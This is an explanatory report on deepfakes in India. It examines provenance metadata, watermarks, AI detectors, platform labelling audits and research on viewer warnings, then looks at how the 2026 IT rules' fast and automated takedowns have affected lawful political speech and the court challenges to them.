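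In 2018, a misleading video edited without AI spread on WhatsApp in India. It seemed to show two men on a motorbike snatching a child who was playing cricket. The footage came from a Pakistani film about child safety, but someone had cut the ending, in which an actor holds up a sign telling viewers to look after their children. Over the next eight weeks, mobs killed at least nine innocent people.

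## Can labels, watermarks and detectors tell viewers what is synthetic?

Labels, watermarks and detectors can identify much of the synthetic media that people make openly with well-known tools, but they are far less reliable against someone who wants to deceive. Even a correct label protects viewers only partly. In experiments, about half of the people who saw a fake confession with a clear warning still treated the confession as evidence.

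The February 2026 rules work only if the company behind an AI tool marks the tool's output, the platform recognises that output when someone uploads it, and the viewer notices the label and takes it into account.

### Provenance metadata

Provenance metadata is attached to a file and records how someone made or edited it and which tool they used. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok.

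An image generator that follows the standard writes a short record into each new file, stating which tool made it and that the tool uses AI. The software also computes a hash, a string of characters that would change if anyone altered the image. It then signs the record and the hash with the company's secret digital key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, then compute the hash again and compare it with the signed one. If both checks succeed, the record came from that company and nobody has altered the image since. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, so the file can also include a record of later edits.

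The signature makes the record hard to forge, but people can still delete it. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) point out in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* that a screenshot is a new file without the old record. Many platforms also strip the record when they process an upload. People can also lose it by accident. The technology news site The Decoder found that a video from OpenAI's Sora generator kept its record if the user clicked the download button, but not if they right-clicked and chose "Save as".

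A missing record is therefore weak evidence that a video is synthetic, since genuine videos usually lack one too. Gorman and Jagtiani (2026), in *AI Impact Summit Commitments Must Counter ‘AI Unreality’ in Politics*, hope the record will become so common that unauthenticated content will "stick out like a sore thumb". They note that major camera makers and Google's Pixel 10 phone now attach it to real photographs by default. Wide adoption would help a newspaper prove that its pictures are real, but it could hurt a villager who films police violence on a cheap phone, because officials could use the missing record as a reason to dismiss the footage.

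### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal built into the image, sound or video itself, so it can survive a screenshot that destroys the metadata. The best-known system is Google's SynthID. Developers typically train two neural networks together. One changes the pixels too slightly for people to see, and the other learns to detect the resulting pattern, even after someone has resized or compressed the picture. Some newer methods add the pattern while the generator is creating the image.

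Anyone can check for a SynthID watermark by giving an image or video to Google's Gemini chatbot and asking whether AI made it, according to EBU Spotlight (2026), a guide from the European Broadcasting Union. In five tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, Gemini recognised Google-made images every time, even after the testers had removed the visible watermarks, but five images are too few to establish an error rate.

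Heavy compression, filters and edits can weaken the hidden signal. EBU Spotlight's staff also saw SynthID's detector miss a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. Meta has its own watermark, Content Seal. Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's detector missed some of the company's own images after they were cropped. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that a heavy crop could remove the signal. These weaknesses matter in India because WhatsApp compresses the pictures and videos people send, and users often crop and screenshot them before forwarding them.

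A watermark detector also works only on the watermarks it is designed to find. OpenAI adopted SynthID in 2026, which should eventually simplify checking, but the company's public detector covers only OpenAI content and cannot yet check videos. A fact-checker with a clip of unknown origin may have to try several companies' tools.

In August 2026, laws in California and the European Union began requiring many AI companies to offer public detectors. That month, WITNESS and Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, examined 13 companies and found that seven did not appear to offer one. Only one of the others had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own generator.

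A watermark detector can't identify synthetic media that has no watermark. Someone who runs free cloning software at home can leave the watermark out, and commercial services sometimes have too. When Sora launched in 2025, the version for software developers added neither the visible watermark nor C2PA metadata, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025).

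### Detectors that look for signs of AI

Other detectors look for traces of AI in the media itself, so they do not need a mark. Developers train a model on large collections of items identified as AI-made or genuine until it separates the two well. The model may learn to use odd textures, unnatural lighting or statistical patterns that people cannot perceive. Nvidia's video detector, for instance, scores each frame and gives an overall probability that the video is synthetic.

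Somebody still has to choose the score above which the platform treats an item as fake. Lowering that threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine recordings.

Detectors are weakest on material unlike their training examples. A new generator may leave different traces, so a detector that did well at first can do badly months later. A voice detector trained mostly on studio recordings in English may also do worse on a noisy phone call in Bhojpuri. The three teams that examined the first Thiagarajan recording in 2023 could not agree on whether it was real.

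*These tools say they can spot AI fakes* (The New York Times, 2026) reports the results of more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots. Most recognised a simple AI portrait of two people laughing. They did worse on an AI image of an invented seaside port, perhaps because developers had trained some of them mainly on faces for security work. Only a few could analyse video, with mixed results. Results were better for audio, which seven tools could check, and the best two recognised synthetic voices even after heavy alteration.

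That result is encouraging for India, where much of the deception in 2024 used cloned voices. But most of the tools missed AI edits to real photographs, and many Indian fakes, such as the Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh clips, mix real and synthetic material.

General chatbots are poor at detecting synthetic media. ChatGPT failed to recognise a fake image it had made moments earlier for The New York Times, and The Decoder reports that ChatGPT missed 92% of videos made with Sora.

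### Why most flags can be wrong

When fakes are rare, most of the items a detector flags can be genuine, even if it classifies almost every item correctly.

Suppose people upload 1,000,000 items to a platform and 1% of them are synthetic, roughly the rate of AI images in Chauchard and Garimella's WhatsApp sample. A detector that catches 95% of synthetic items and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic items. It would also flag 19,800 of the 990,000 genuine items, so only about 32% of the 29,300 flagged items would be synthetic.

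The result depends heavily on how common synthetic media is. The table uses the same detector and the same million uploads.

| Share of uploads that are synthetic | Synthetic items flagged | Genuine items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 19,980 | 5% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| 25% | 237,500 | 15,000 | 94% |

The last row is realistic for some parts of social media. AI Forensics, a research group, found AI imagery in roughly a quarter of the top TikTok search results for hashtags such as #health and #trump. A detector could work well on those results and still produce mostly false alarms on family videos. The first row is closer to what a platform faces if it looks only for political deepfakes, which are much rarer than synthetic media in general.

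If 1% of uploads are synthetic, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1% for nine out of ten flags to be correct. They could raise the threshold for flagging an upload, but the detector would then miss more fakes.

Having people check the flagged items would still leave many errors. In Müller and Choong's listening game, players recognised 71.2% of synthetic clips and 64.1% of real ones. Reviewers with the same accuracy would confirm about 6,800 of the correct flags and about 7,100 of the wrong ones among the 29,300. This assumes that clips which confuse the detector are no harder than average for people to judge. Reviewers need other evidence, such as the original footage or a witness from the rally, and finding it takes time.

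If a platform labels a genuine recording of a minister as AI-generated, the minister can cite the label as proof of innocence. Large platforms in India must use technical measures to verify uploaders' declarations about whether content is synthetic, but WITNESS warns that compulsory automated checks will create false confidence unless regulators admit how unreliable the tools are.

### India's own detection projects

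The Indian government is paying for detectors of its own. It has approved 13 projects under the Safe and Trusted AI part of its IndiaAI Mission, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026). Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, described three of them to the Lok Sabha in July and August 2026:

- Saakshya, from the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) in Jodhpur and Madras, is a "multi-agent framework" for detecting deepfakes. The term usually means that several AI programs each handle part of a task and combine their findings.
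- AI Vishleshak aims to improve the detection of forged audio and video.
- A project at IIT Kharagpur aims to detect cloned voices in real time, which could let a system warn someone during a phone call.

IANS's July and August reports give no accuracy figure for any of the three tools. A single percentage would not be very informative anyway. The researchers would need to publish both the false-alarm rate and the share of fakes caught, and test the tools on output from new generators, files that have passed through WhatsApp, and several Indian languages.

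The projects could still fill a gap. American companies have little commercial reason to collect thousands of hours of cloned speech in Maithili or Assamese, but a public institute could do so and share the recordings with other developers. The voice project looks the most useful for elections because many Indian fakes rely on sound.

### Do platforms label what they could recognise?

Platforms often fail to label AI content even when the file contains a mark that identifies it. In October 2025, The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it carried C2PA metadata, and posted it to eight large platforms with their default settings. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, and it put the notice in a description that viewers had to click to open. All eight platforms removed the metadata, so nobody who downloaded the clip could check its origin that way.

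Indicator got similar results that month in a larger test of 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the posts, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14% (Indicator).

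Many of the remaining failures occur because AI companies write the same information in different places, according to IPTC (2026), the body that maintains metadata standards for the news industry. Meta puts it in an ordinary photo-metadata field. OpenAI and Google put it in a C2PA record, but use different versions of the standard. LinkedIn reads C2PA but not the ordinary field, so it recognised everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest reads both, but could not handle Google's more complex version. Each platform could therefore recognise two of the three companies' output, which would explain why both scored 67%.

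Engineers could fix this fairly quickly. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the information in both places. The Indian rules do not help much because, as WITNESS points out, they require permanent metadata without naming an open standard. A company could comply by inventing a format that no other platform reads. The EU's AI Act puts more pressure on the companies that make the tools. It requires machine-readable marks in AI output and allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, according to *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025).

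The audits probably overstate how well platforms do against deliberate deception, since the testers used mainstream tools and someone trying to mislead voters can choose a tool that adds no marks. But platforms in India must now ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic, so honest users' posts there should carry a label even if the metadata is missing.

There appears to be no published audit of this kind for India since the rules took effect on 20 February. The closest evidence is The Quint's set of 19 unlabelled election videos, which gives no failure rate. By August the government was dissatisfied enough to threaten Meta with enforcement unless the company did more to control AI-generated content (McConvey, 2026, *India warns Meta to curb AI-generated content or face enforcement*). A university could run an audit at little cost, using Indian accounts and clips in Indian languages. Indicator's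 audit took only a few weeks and a couple of hundred files.

### What do viewers do with a label?

Labels can only inform viewers who notice them. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, found 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube that mainly posted AI videos of American soldiers during the 2026 Iran war. The videos had 29.6 million views. Some carried AI labels, but commenters on them did not seem to realise that the soldiers were not real.

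#### People who know a video is fake

A deepfake can also influence viewers who have read a warning about it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 673 people in total. In the first two, participants watched what looked like secret footage of "John Carter", a fictional local official, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake with another actor's face.

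Before watching the video, some participants read a specific warning that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a generic warning that deepfakes exist, and the rest read no warning. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the admission. The table gives the share of participants in the second experiment who thought Carter was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

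| Video | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Admission covered by noise | 10.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

The specific warning nearly halved the deepfake's influence, but 47.1% is still far above the 10.4% in the control group. Some of these people may have distrusted the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky also looked at participants who had read a warning and agreed that the video was fake. Across the three experiments, 45% to 54% of them still relied on the video to conclude that the person was guilty.

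These figures may exaggerate the problem. Carter did not exist, so participants may have judged him as they would a film character, who can be guilty within a fictional story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. The groups were also small, with 34 to 48 people in each group in the second experiment. Participants knew almost nothing else about Carter, while voters have usually formed an opinion of a chief minister before they see a fake. Still, Petrova describes a similar result for two real politicians, whose reputations suffered even among viewers who doubted the videos.

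The bottom half of the table shows the harm a wrong label can do. When the researchers told people that the real recording was a deepfake, the share who relied on it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. A dishonest politician could expect some benefit from persuading a platform to label a genuine confession as a deepfake.

Generic warnings did not make participants more likely to think that the video was a deepfake, but made them less willing to believe a real confession. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using them. India's public awareness campaigns include 6,650 cyber security workshops that have reached more than 1.1 million people. For these campaigns, teaching people how to trace a clip to its source is probably safer than just telling them that deepfakes are everywhere.

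Clark and Lewandowsky also worked on a larger follow-up, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), which consisted of two experiments in Britain with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a witness accused a politician of being the driver. A warning again reduced the video's effect without removing it. In the second experiment, some participants also heard a voiceover say that the witness had convictions for fraud. When they got a warning as well, the video still had about half the effect it had on viewers who got no warning and heard that the witness was a respected doctor.

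In the first experiment, British viewers found the witness more reliable and less likely to be fake when she spoke with an Indian accent, although Spearing and colleagues had expected them to trust her less. One possible reason for the result is that people notice flaws in synthetic speech more easily when they know the accent well. If so, a fake speech by a Tamil politician might be more convincing in Delhi than in Chennai, though nobody has tested this.

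Warnings on real platforms are likely to have less effect than these experiments suggest. Spearing and colleagues showed their warnings alone on the screen for at least five seconds, whereas a social media label is usually a few small words beside a moving video.

#### Posts without a label

An AI label describes how an image was made, but many people use it to judge whether the post is true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed news posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each post paired a true or false claim with an AI-generated or human-made image, and only some participants saw AI labels.

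Participants correctly rejected false claims that came with AI images 84.9% of the time when the images were labeled and 82.1% of the time when they were not. But people who saw labels also became less willing to believe true claims that came with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images. Overall, they became slightly worse at telling true posts from false ones. Most of them still liked the labels, and 75.7% wanted them on real platforms.

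*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people. Labels reduced belief in posts with AI images even when the claims were true, and labelling only some of the AI images made the unlabelled content seem more authentic.

In India, this side effect would help people who spread conventional fakes. An old photograph of a riot with a false caption needs no AI label, so users who learn to expect labels on fakes may trust it more. Voters may also doubt what a leader said if the party labels an accurate AI translation of the speech.

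It is less clear whether deepfakes that escape labelling also gain credibility. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each participant saw 12 posts, six with AI images, and said whether the event in each picture had really happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images carried a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

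On a scale from 0 to 1, the "AI-generated" label lowered an image's rating by 0.091, and "Misleading" had almost the same effect. Seeing labels on some posts raised the ratings of unlabelled images by 0.019. Most of that increase seems to have come from higher ratings of authentic photographs, which would be a good outcome. The estimated increase for unlabelled AI images alone was 0.011, too small to distinguish from chance.

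These numbers allow a rough estimate of the share of AI images a platform has to label before labelling does any good. If a platform labels 67% of them, as LinkedIn did in Indicator's second audit, and the 0.019 figure applies to the images it misses, the average rating of AI images falls by about 0.055, a modest improvement. At Instagram's 14%, the average rises by 0.003, or falls by 0.004 if the 0.011 figure is used instead. Either way, labels at Instagram's rate would leave users about as likely to believe AI images as if there were no labels.

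The calculation assumes that the side effect stays the same when labels are rarer than in the experiment. The effect could well be weaker, since people who rarely see labels have less reason to infer anything from a missing one. But the calculation also treats all AI images alike, and the makers of deceptive ones have the most reason to avoid labels. A platform could label two-thirds of its AI content, mostly greetings and advertisements, and still miss nearly every fake made to mislead voters.

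## What has fast and automatic removal done to political speech?

Fast and automatic removal has taken lawful political posts offline in India, including birthday greetings between party workers and reports on court hearings. Nobody outside the platforms knows how often this happens. Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, about 131 times as many as in the previous six months. There appears to be no public breakdown of how many were deepfakes.

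Labeling a harmful video leaves it online, so officials who want to stop it from spreading need the power to remove it. Indian officials had that power before 2026, but the February 2026 rules made removal much faster. Under those rules, one official notice can also lead a platform's software to block thousands of copies that no official has seen.

### Blocking orders and removal notices

For more than a decade, officials relied mainly on Section 69A of the IT Act, which lets the central government order platforms to block content on limited grounds, such as national sovereignty and public order. The Supreme Court upheld this section in 2015 in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, where it also struck down a separate law against offensive online posts. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) explains that the court accepted Section 69A because its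 grounds were narrow and its procedure protected speakers. Officials had to give written reasons, and the people affected had a chance to respond.

Those protections are weaker in practice. Under the government's 2009 blocking rules, officials must keep requests confidential and can postpone the hearing in an emergency, so a user may never learn why a post disappeared.

Section 79(3)(b) gives officials a less direct power. A platform loses safe harbour if it leaves content up after a court or the government notifies it that the content is unlawful. The platform can legally ignore a notice, but it then risks having to answer in court for the post. Rule 3(1)(d) sets out how officials send these notices and now gives platforms three hours to comply.

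The grounds for a notice are much wider than those for a blocking order. SCC Online lists them as defamation, contempt of court, incitement and any information prohibited by law. In *Shreya Singhal*, the Supreme Court had limited Section 79(3)(b) to the grounds on which the Constitution allows restrictions on speech. Those grounds include defamation and contempt but not the breach of just any Indian statute, and critics of the current system rely heavily on that difference.

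In 2023, according to Sinha, the government authorised central and state agencies, including police forces, to send such notices. In 2024 it launched Sahyog, an online portal that delivers them directly to platforms.

| | Section 69A order | Section 79(3)(b) notice |
|---|---|---|
| Who can issue it | The central government | A central or state officer with written authority |
| Grounds | A short list, including sovereignty and public order | Anything that an Indian law prohibits |
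| Hearing for the user | Yes, except in an emergency | None required |
| Reasons | Written, but usually confidential | Written, and sent to the platform |
| Where a user can challenge it | A High Court | A High Court |

The February rules require each officer to have authority "by order in writing" (Gazette of India, 2026). In May 2026, for example, the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) authorised its joint secretary for films to send notices under the Cinematograph Act.

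Some police notices seem to have come from officers well below the required rank of deputy inspector general. *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* (Singh, 2026) describes two notices from police in two districts of Uttar Pradesh, which X forwarded to Sachin Gupta, a freelance journalist. One was about a video of a Hindu activist announcing that he would perform a ritual at an Islamic seminary. The other was about a video of pilgrims blocking a highway, and the police said the video promoted violence. Gupta says that inspectors sent both notices, and that senior officers in the two districts told him they were unaware of them. If he is right, neither notice met the rules, but a platform with three hours to act has little time to check an officer's rank.

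#### Whether users find out, and how they can appeal

The rules do not require anyone to tell users about a removal order. But in October 2026 a High Court held that authorities must notify affected users, because natural justice requires that people know the case against them and be able to answer it (Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026)). Courts in other states may follow that ruling but do not have to.

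A user can complain to the platform's grievance officer and then appeal to a committee that the central government appoints. This can work if the platform made a mistake, such as blocking the wrong post. It is much less useful against an official notice, which the grievance officer cannot cancel. The user has to petition a High Court for that, which costs money and is difficult without a copy of the notice.

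### How exact-copy blocking works

Since 2021, Rule 4(4) had required significant social media intermediaries to "endeavour to deploy technology-based measures" to find certain material. The February amendment replaced those words with "deploy appropriate technical measures", according to The Gazette of India, so trying to deploy them is no longer enough to comply.

The amendment did not change what platforms must look for. The rule covers depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, and anything "exactly identical" to content the platform has already removed under Rule 3(1)(d). This includes synthetic content, so if the police have a deepfake removed from Instagram, Instagram must look for identical copies.

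Matching systems of this kind usually work as follows:

1. An authorised officer sends a notice through Sahyog with a link to a post, and the platform blocks the post.
2. The platform's software turns the picture or video into a short code, or fingerprint, and adds it to a list of removed material.
3. The software fingerprints other posts, including old ones, and compares them with the list.
4. If it finds a match, the platform hides the post from people in India. Users elsewhere can usually still see it, a practice known as geo-blocking.
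5. The person who posted it receives an automated message.

The software can produce two kinds of fingerprint. A strict one changes completely if anyone alters the file, so it rarely matches the wrong picture but misses cropped or compressed copies. A looser one stays similar when a picture changes a little, so it catches more copies but may also match a different picture. A rule limited to "exactly identical" content seems to require the strict kind. Strict matching catches anyone who reposts a deepfake unchanged, perhaps to criticise it, but someone spreading the deepfake can evade it by trimming a second off the video.

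Even a perfect match can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a politician threatens a minority at a rally and the police order the removal of a clip of the speech. If a journalist posts the same clip to report the threat, its fingerprint will be identical, and the comparison may not include the caption that makes the journalist's purpose clear. Gupta made a similar complaint about removal notices, which he called an attempt "to eliminate the messenger".

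Exact-copy blocking also repeats any mistake in the original notice. If an officer wrongly orders the removal of a cartoon, the software will block every copy it finds without checking whether the order was lawful. Rule 4(4) contains no procedure for taking an item off the list if a court later cancels the notice.

The 2021 rule requires platforms' measures to be proportionate with regard to free speech and privacy. Platforms must also provide human oversight and review their tools for accuracy and bias. The February amendment replaced only the rule's opening words, so these safeguards still apply. A platform that blocked many harmless posts while trying to comply might therefore be breaking the rule.

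### What the removal figures count

*India*, a page in Meta's transparency reports, counts content that Meta has restricted under local law. These are generally posts that break a country's law but not Meta's own standards. Meta removes posts worldwide if they break its standards and counts them separately, so the Indian total probably leaves out a lot of fraud, sexual abuse material and deceptive deepfakes.

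| Period | Items Meta restricted in India under local law |
|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | More than 28,000 |
| July to December 2025 | 41,357 |
| January to June 2026 | 5.44 million |

The figure for early 2025 comes from Digital Rights Monitor (2026) and the other two from Sinha. Restrictions were already rising before platforms had to search for copies. Newslaundry's *Takedown orders surge on Meta amid crackdown on posts mocking Modi* (2026) reports that Meta took down three times as much content on government orders in the first half of 2025 as in the same period of 2023. That rise was steady, but the increase in 2026 is much larger.

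Meta attributes the jump to software that finds "100% identical copies", not to a rise in formal government orders. The timing supports this explanation. *India*, a statement by the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF), cites an April 2026 report in The Hindu that India had become one of a few countries where Facebook and Instagram "automatically restrict content, at scale". If nearly all of the 5.44 million restrictions came after 20 February, Meta made about 41,500 a day, so each day's total roughly equalled that of the whole previous half-year.

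Meta restricted more content under local laws in India than in any other country except Indonesia, which had 20.6 million restrictions, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's India content restrictions jump 131-fold to 5.44 million* (2026). The two countries accounted for about 96% of these restrictions worldwide. Automatic enforcement of national law is therefore still unusual among the countries where Meta operates.

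The Indian government reports that agencies sent platforms removal notices for about 298,000 web links between March and July 2026. State governments flagged more than 244,000 of them, or 82%, according to Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026). The links covered several platforms, and each can point to one post or a whole account.

The high share from the states complicates the accusation that Modi's government is directing the removals, because parties that oppose the BJP govern some of those states. In 2024, when Mamata Banerjee's party ran West Bengal, police there threatened people over a video of her. The power to remove posts within three hours is useful to any party in office, including the BJP's opponents.

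The two figures cannot be added together, because they cover different periods and count different things. But even if all 298,000 links had pointed to Facebook or Instagram, Meta would have made about 18 restrictions for each one. This supports Meta's claim that most of the items it restricted were copies.

Neither figure is a count of deepfakes. The government says all the links concerned cybercrime or other unlawful activity, which could range from a fake investment scheme to an insult to a minister. Sahyog notices cite the law a post allegedly breaks, so officials could probably publish a breakdown by offence fairly easily. They could also ask agencies to record whether the content was synthetic, which would show how much of the system's work concerns the threat Birla and Vaishnaw described.

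X, where many Indian political arguments take place, does not publish comparable figures, according to Newslaundry. The real total is therefore higher than Meta's by an unknown amount.

The number of mistakes is also unknown. If 1% of Meta's restrictions were wrong, to take an illustrative figure, Meta restricted about 54,000 legitimate posts in six months, more than all the content it restricted in India in the second half of 2025. A system this large therefore needs a very low error rate.

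### The disputed posts

#### Youth Congress and Rahul Gandhi

On 25 November 2026, Manu Jain, who runs social media for the Congress party's youth wing, petitioned the Delhi High Court over posts that Meta had made unavailable in India. The posts featured Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition in the Lok Sabha. Jha (2026), in *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name*, lists a wedding invitation to Gandhi, birthday wishes between party workers, tributes to a former prime minister, and photographs of workers with Gandhi.

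Party members received notices about these posts between 29 September and 23 November. Some of the posts had been online for months. Meta blocked one about Gandhi's lecture at the University of Chicago and restored it the same day. Each notice mentioned an automated system and the IT Rules. "No order, notice, reason or even a 'legal request' has been disclosed," according to the petition.

Jain alleges that Meta's software uses Gandhi's name and photograph as keywords, noting that one or the other appears in every blocked post. This is weak evidence because Congress workers post about Gandhi constantly, so almost any sample of their blocked posts would feature him. A better test would compare how often Meta blocks posts showing Gandhi with how often it blocks similar posts showing other politicians.

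But Meta's explanation does not fit these posts very well either. It seems unlikely that a wedding invitation was a "100% identical" copy of something officials had ordered removed. Officials may have targeted another post that used the same photograph of Gandhi, and the software may then have blocked every post containing that photograph, even when the rest of the post was different. Meta has described the system as an "unprecedented" technical effort that it is still refining, so mistakes are possible.

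Meta could settle much of this by telling the court which removed item each post matched. If the posts were identical to those items, the rule or the original notices are at fault, but if they weren't, Meta blocked more than the rule requires.

#### LiveLaw and Satish Acharya

In late October 2026, Instagram restricted two reels in which LiveLaw, a legal news site, reported on Supreme Court proceedings. The software may have matched courtroom footage that also appeared in a removed post, though that is only a guess. Indian law strongly protects fair and accurate court reports, so a human reviewer would probably have left the reels up.

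From September to October, Instagram's automated systems restricted the account of Satish Acharya, a well-known political cartoonist, as well as individual posts, according to Sinha. Rule 4(4) requires platforms to look for copies of particular items and does not mention restricting accounts. Meta may penalise accounts when several of their posts match a list of removed material, but Acharya draws original cartoons, which would match only if someone had already had them removed.

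In mid-November, the digital-rights group SFLC.in reported that Meta was also withholding Instagram posts about a memoir by Sonia Gandhi, a former Congress president and Rahul Gandhi's mother. Most of the known examples therefore involve journalists, critics of the government or its main opponents. These people are also more likely to complain publicly and have access to lawyers. A shopkeeper whose advertisement vanished would probably just post another, so the known cases do not show whether the system is biased against the opposition.

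#### Removals that officials requested

Some disputed removals resulted from orders rather than software. In March, Newslaundry reported on orders against posts mocking Modi, and said that the government has often targeted accounts run by people abroad or content about particular ministries, such as railways. Vaishnaw is responsible for both the removal rules and the railways ministry.

On government orders, Instagram removed a video report by the Environmental Reporting Collective about land earmarked for a data centre. Reporters Without Borders has called for Instagram to restore it, objecting that the authorities offered no justification and no opportunity to challenge the decision.

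The largest account involved belongs to the Cockroach Janta Party, a satirical movement that young Indians formed after the chief justice compared unemployed youth to cockroaches in May 2026. Its Instagram page has more than 24 million followers, more than any Indian political party's, according to *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026). The page became temporarily unavailable in India after the movement held a protest on 20 July over a leaked exam paper. Its founder, Abhijeet Dipke, blamed Modi. The restriction cut the organisers off from their main audience at a crucial moment but did not stop the campaign, and the education minister resigned on 25 July.

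#### The prime minister's own post

In August 2026, Meta also wrongly restricted a selfie video on Modi's Facebook page. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologised to the minister, according to The Hitavada's *Govt questioning Meta if company following law of land*. A parliamentary committee demanded that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, apologise within three days, and warned that the company could lose its legal immunity.

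The episode shows that Meta's mistakes affect the government as well as the opposition, but that Meta can respond to them very differently. A senior Meta executive apologized over Modi's post, while Meta's lawyers told the Youth Congress to take its complaint to the grievance officer. The committee's threat may help to explain the difference, because Meta has far more to fear from an angry government than from a user.

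### The case for speed and the free-speech objections

Officials have a reasonable argument for acting quickly, since a false video can reach most of its audience within hours.

The argument for blocking copies is even stronger when a post has an identifiable victim. Without automatic matching, a woman whose face someone has put into a sexual video would have to report every new upload, and her harassers could post copies faster than she could report them. Few critics of Rule 4(4) would want platforms to stop searching for such material.

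Political speech is harder to moderate automatically because its legality often depends on context. An intimate image shared without consent is harmful wherever it appears, but a clip of a minister's speech can be propaganda on one account and evidence on another. Rule 4(4) treats both the same way once an officer has sent a notice. A narrower rule could require automatic matching for sexual abuse material and intimate images, and have a person check matches that involve politicians or news.

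Akash Karmakar, a technology lawyer, told Reuters that the three-hour limit assumes "no application of mind or real world ability to resist compliance", as Digital Rights Monitor reports. Section 79(3)(b) formally leaves platforms free to refuse a notice they think unlawful, but few will risk their safe harbour by refusing when they have only three hours to decide. That freedom matters a lot to the government's legal case, because without it a notice works much like a blocking order but lacks the safeguards the Supreme Court relied on in 2015.

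Sinha makes this argument most directly, accusing Modi's government of building a parallel removal system outside those safeguards. The duty to give reasons, one of the November 2025 safeguards a defender could cite, does little for speakers because the reasons go to the platform. A speaker who never sees them cannot answer them, and the platform has little incentive to argue on the speaker's behalf.

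Jain's petition attacks automatic blocking on similar grounds. He told the court that Meta's system restricts posts without prior notice, reasons or a hearing (Biswas, 2026, *Meta opposes IYC plea in Delhi HC*). He also argues that the system has become "an instrument for the suppression of lawful political expression". A hearing before each block would be impossible with millions of copies, and pointless when the copy is of child abuse. A review afterwards would be practical, provided the user learned which item had triggered the match.

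Meta mainly argues that Jain has come to court too early. Its lawyer, Arvind Datar, said on 3 December that the Youth Congress had not used the grievance procedure in the IT Rules, and that the dispute about the law was between Jain and the central government. Hindustan Times' *Youth Congress should approach grievance officer over Rahul Gandhi-related posts* (2026) gives the same account.

Datar is right that the government, which wrote Rule 4(4), should have to defend it. The grievance procedure could have restored individual posts faster than a court. But that procedure cannot settle whether the rule is constitutional, and having users report errors one by one is a poor way to fix a fault in software that makes thousands of decisions a day.

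The government seems uneasy about automation too. In August it asked Meta for more human oversight and transparency in moderation, and for stronger safeguards against deepfakes, according to Telangana Today's *Government asks Meta to align content policies with Indian laws* (2026). These requests conflict to some extent, because having people check more decisions while also acting on more content within hours would, across millions of posts, require a very large staff who can read many Indian languages.

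### Where the court cases stand

No court has yet struck down Sahyog or the amended Rule 4(4).

| Who brought the case | Court | What they challenge | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Karnataka High Court | Sahyog and removal notices | Dismissed in September 2025; X said it would appeal |
| Kunal Kamra and Haresh Jagtiani | Bombay High Court | Sahyog and the rules on removal | Adjourned indefinitely on 11 September 2026 |
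| SFLC.in | Delhi High Court | Two police notices sent to X | Listed for hearing on 6 November 2026 |
| LiveLaw | Delhi High Court | The restriction of two reels, and Rule 4(4) | Court asked the other side to respond on 19 November 2026 |
| Manu Jain, Youth Congress | Delhi High Court | Blocked posts, and Rule 4(4) | Adjourned to 18 January 2027 |

X lost partly because the Karnataka court held that a foreign company could not claim the right to free speech, which the Indian Constitution guarantees to citizens. The judge also regarded Sahyog as a legitimate way for the state and platforms to cooperate against unlawful content. Indian users and organisations brought the later cases, so the government will find it harder to avoid the free-speech question.

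Kamra, a comedian who often mocks politicians, is one of those users, but his case has moved slowly. The government had still not filed a reply by mid-July 2026, when the court gave it until 29 July (Benwal (2026), in *Bombay High Court Gives Centre Till July 29 To Respond*). The court then adjourned his petition and a similar one from Jagtiani, a senior lawyer, without setting a new date (Benwal (2026), in *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*). The delay favours the government because platforms have to keep complying with notices in the meantime.

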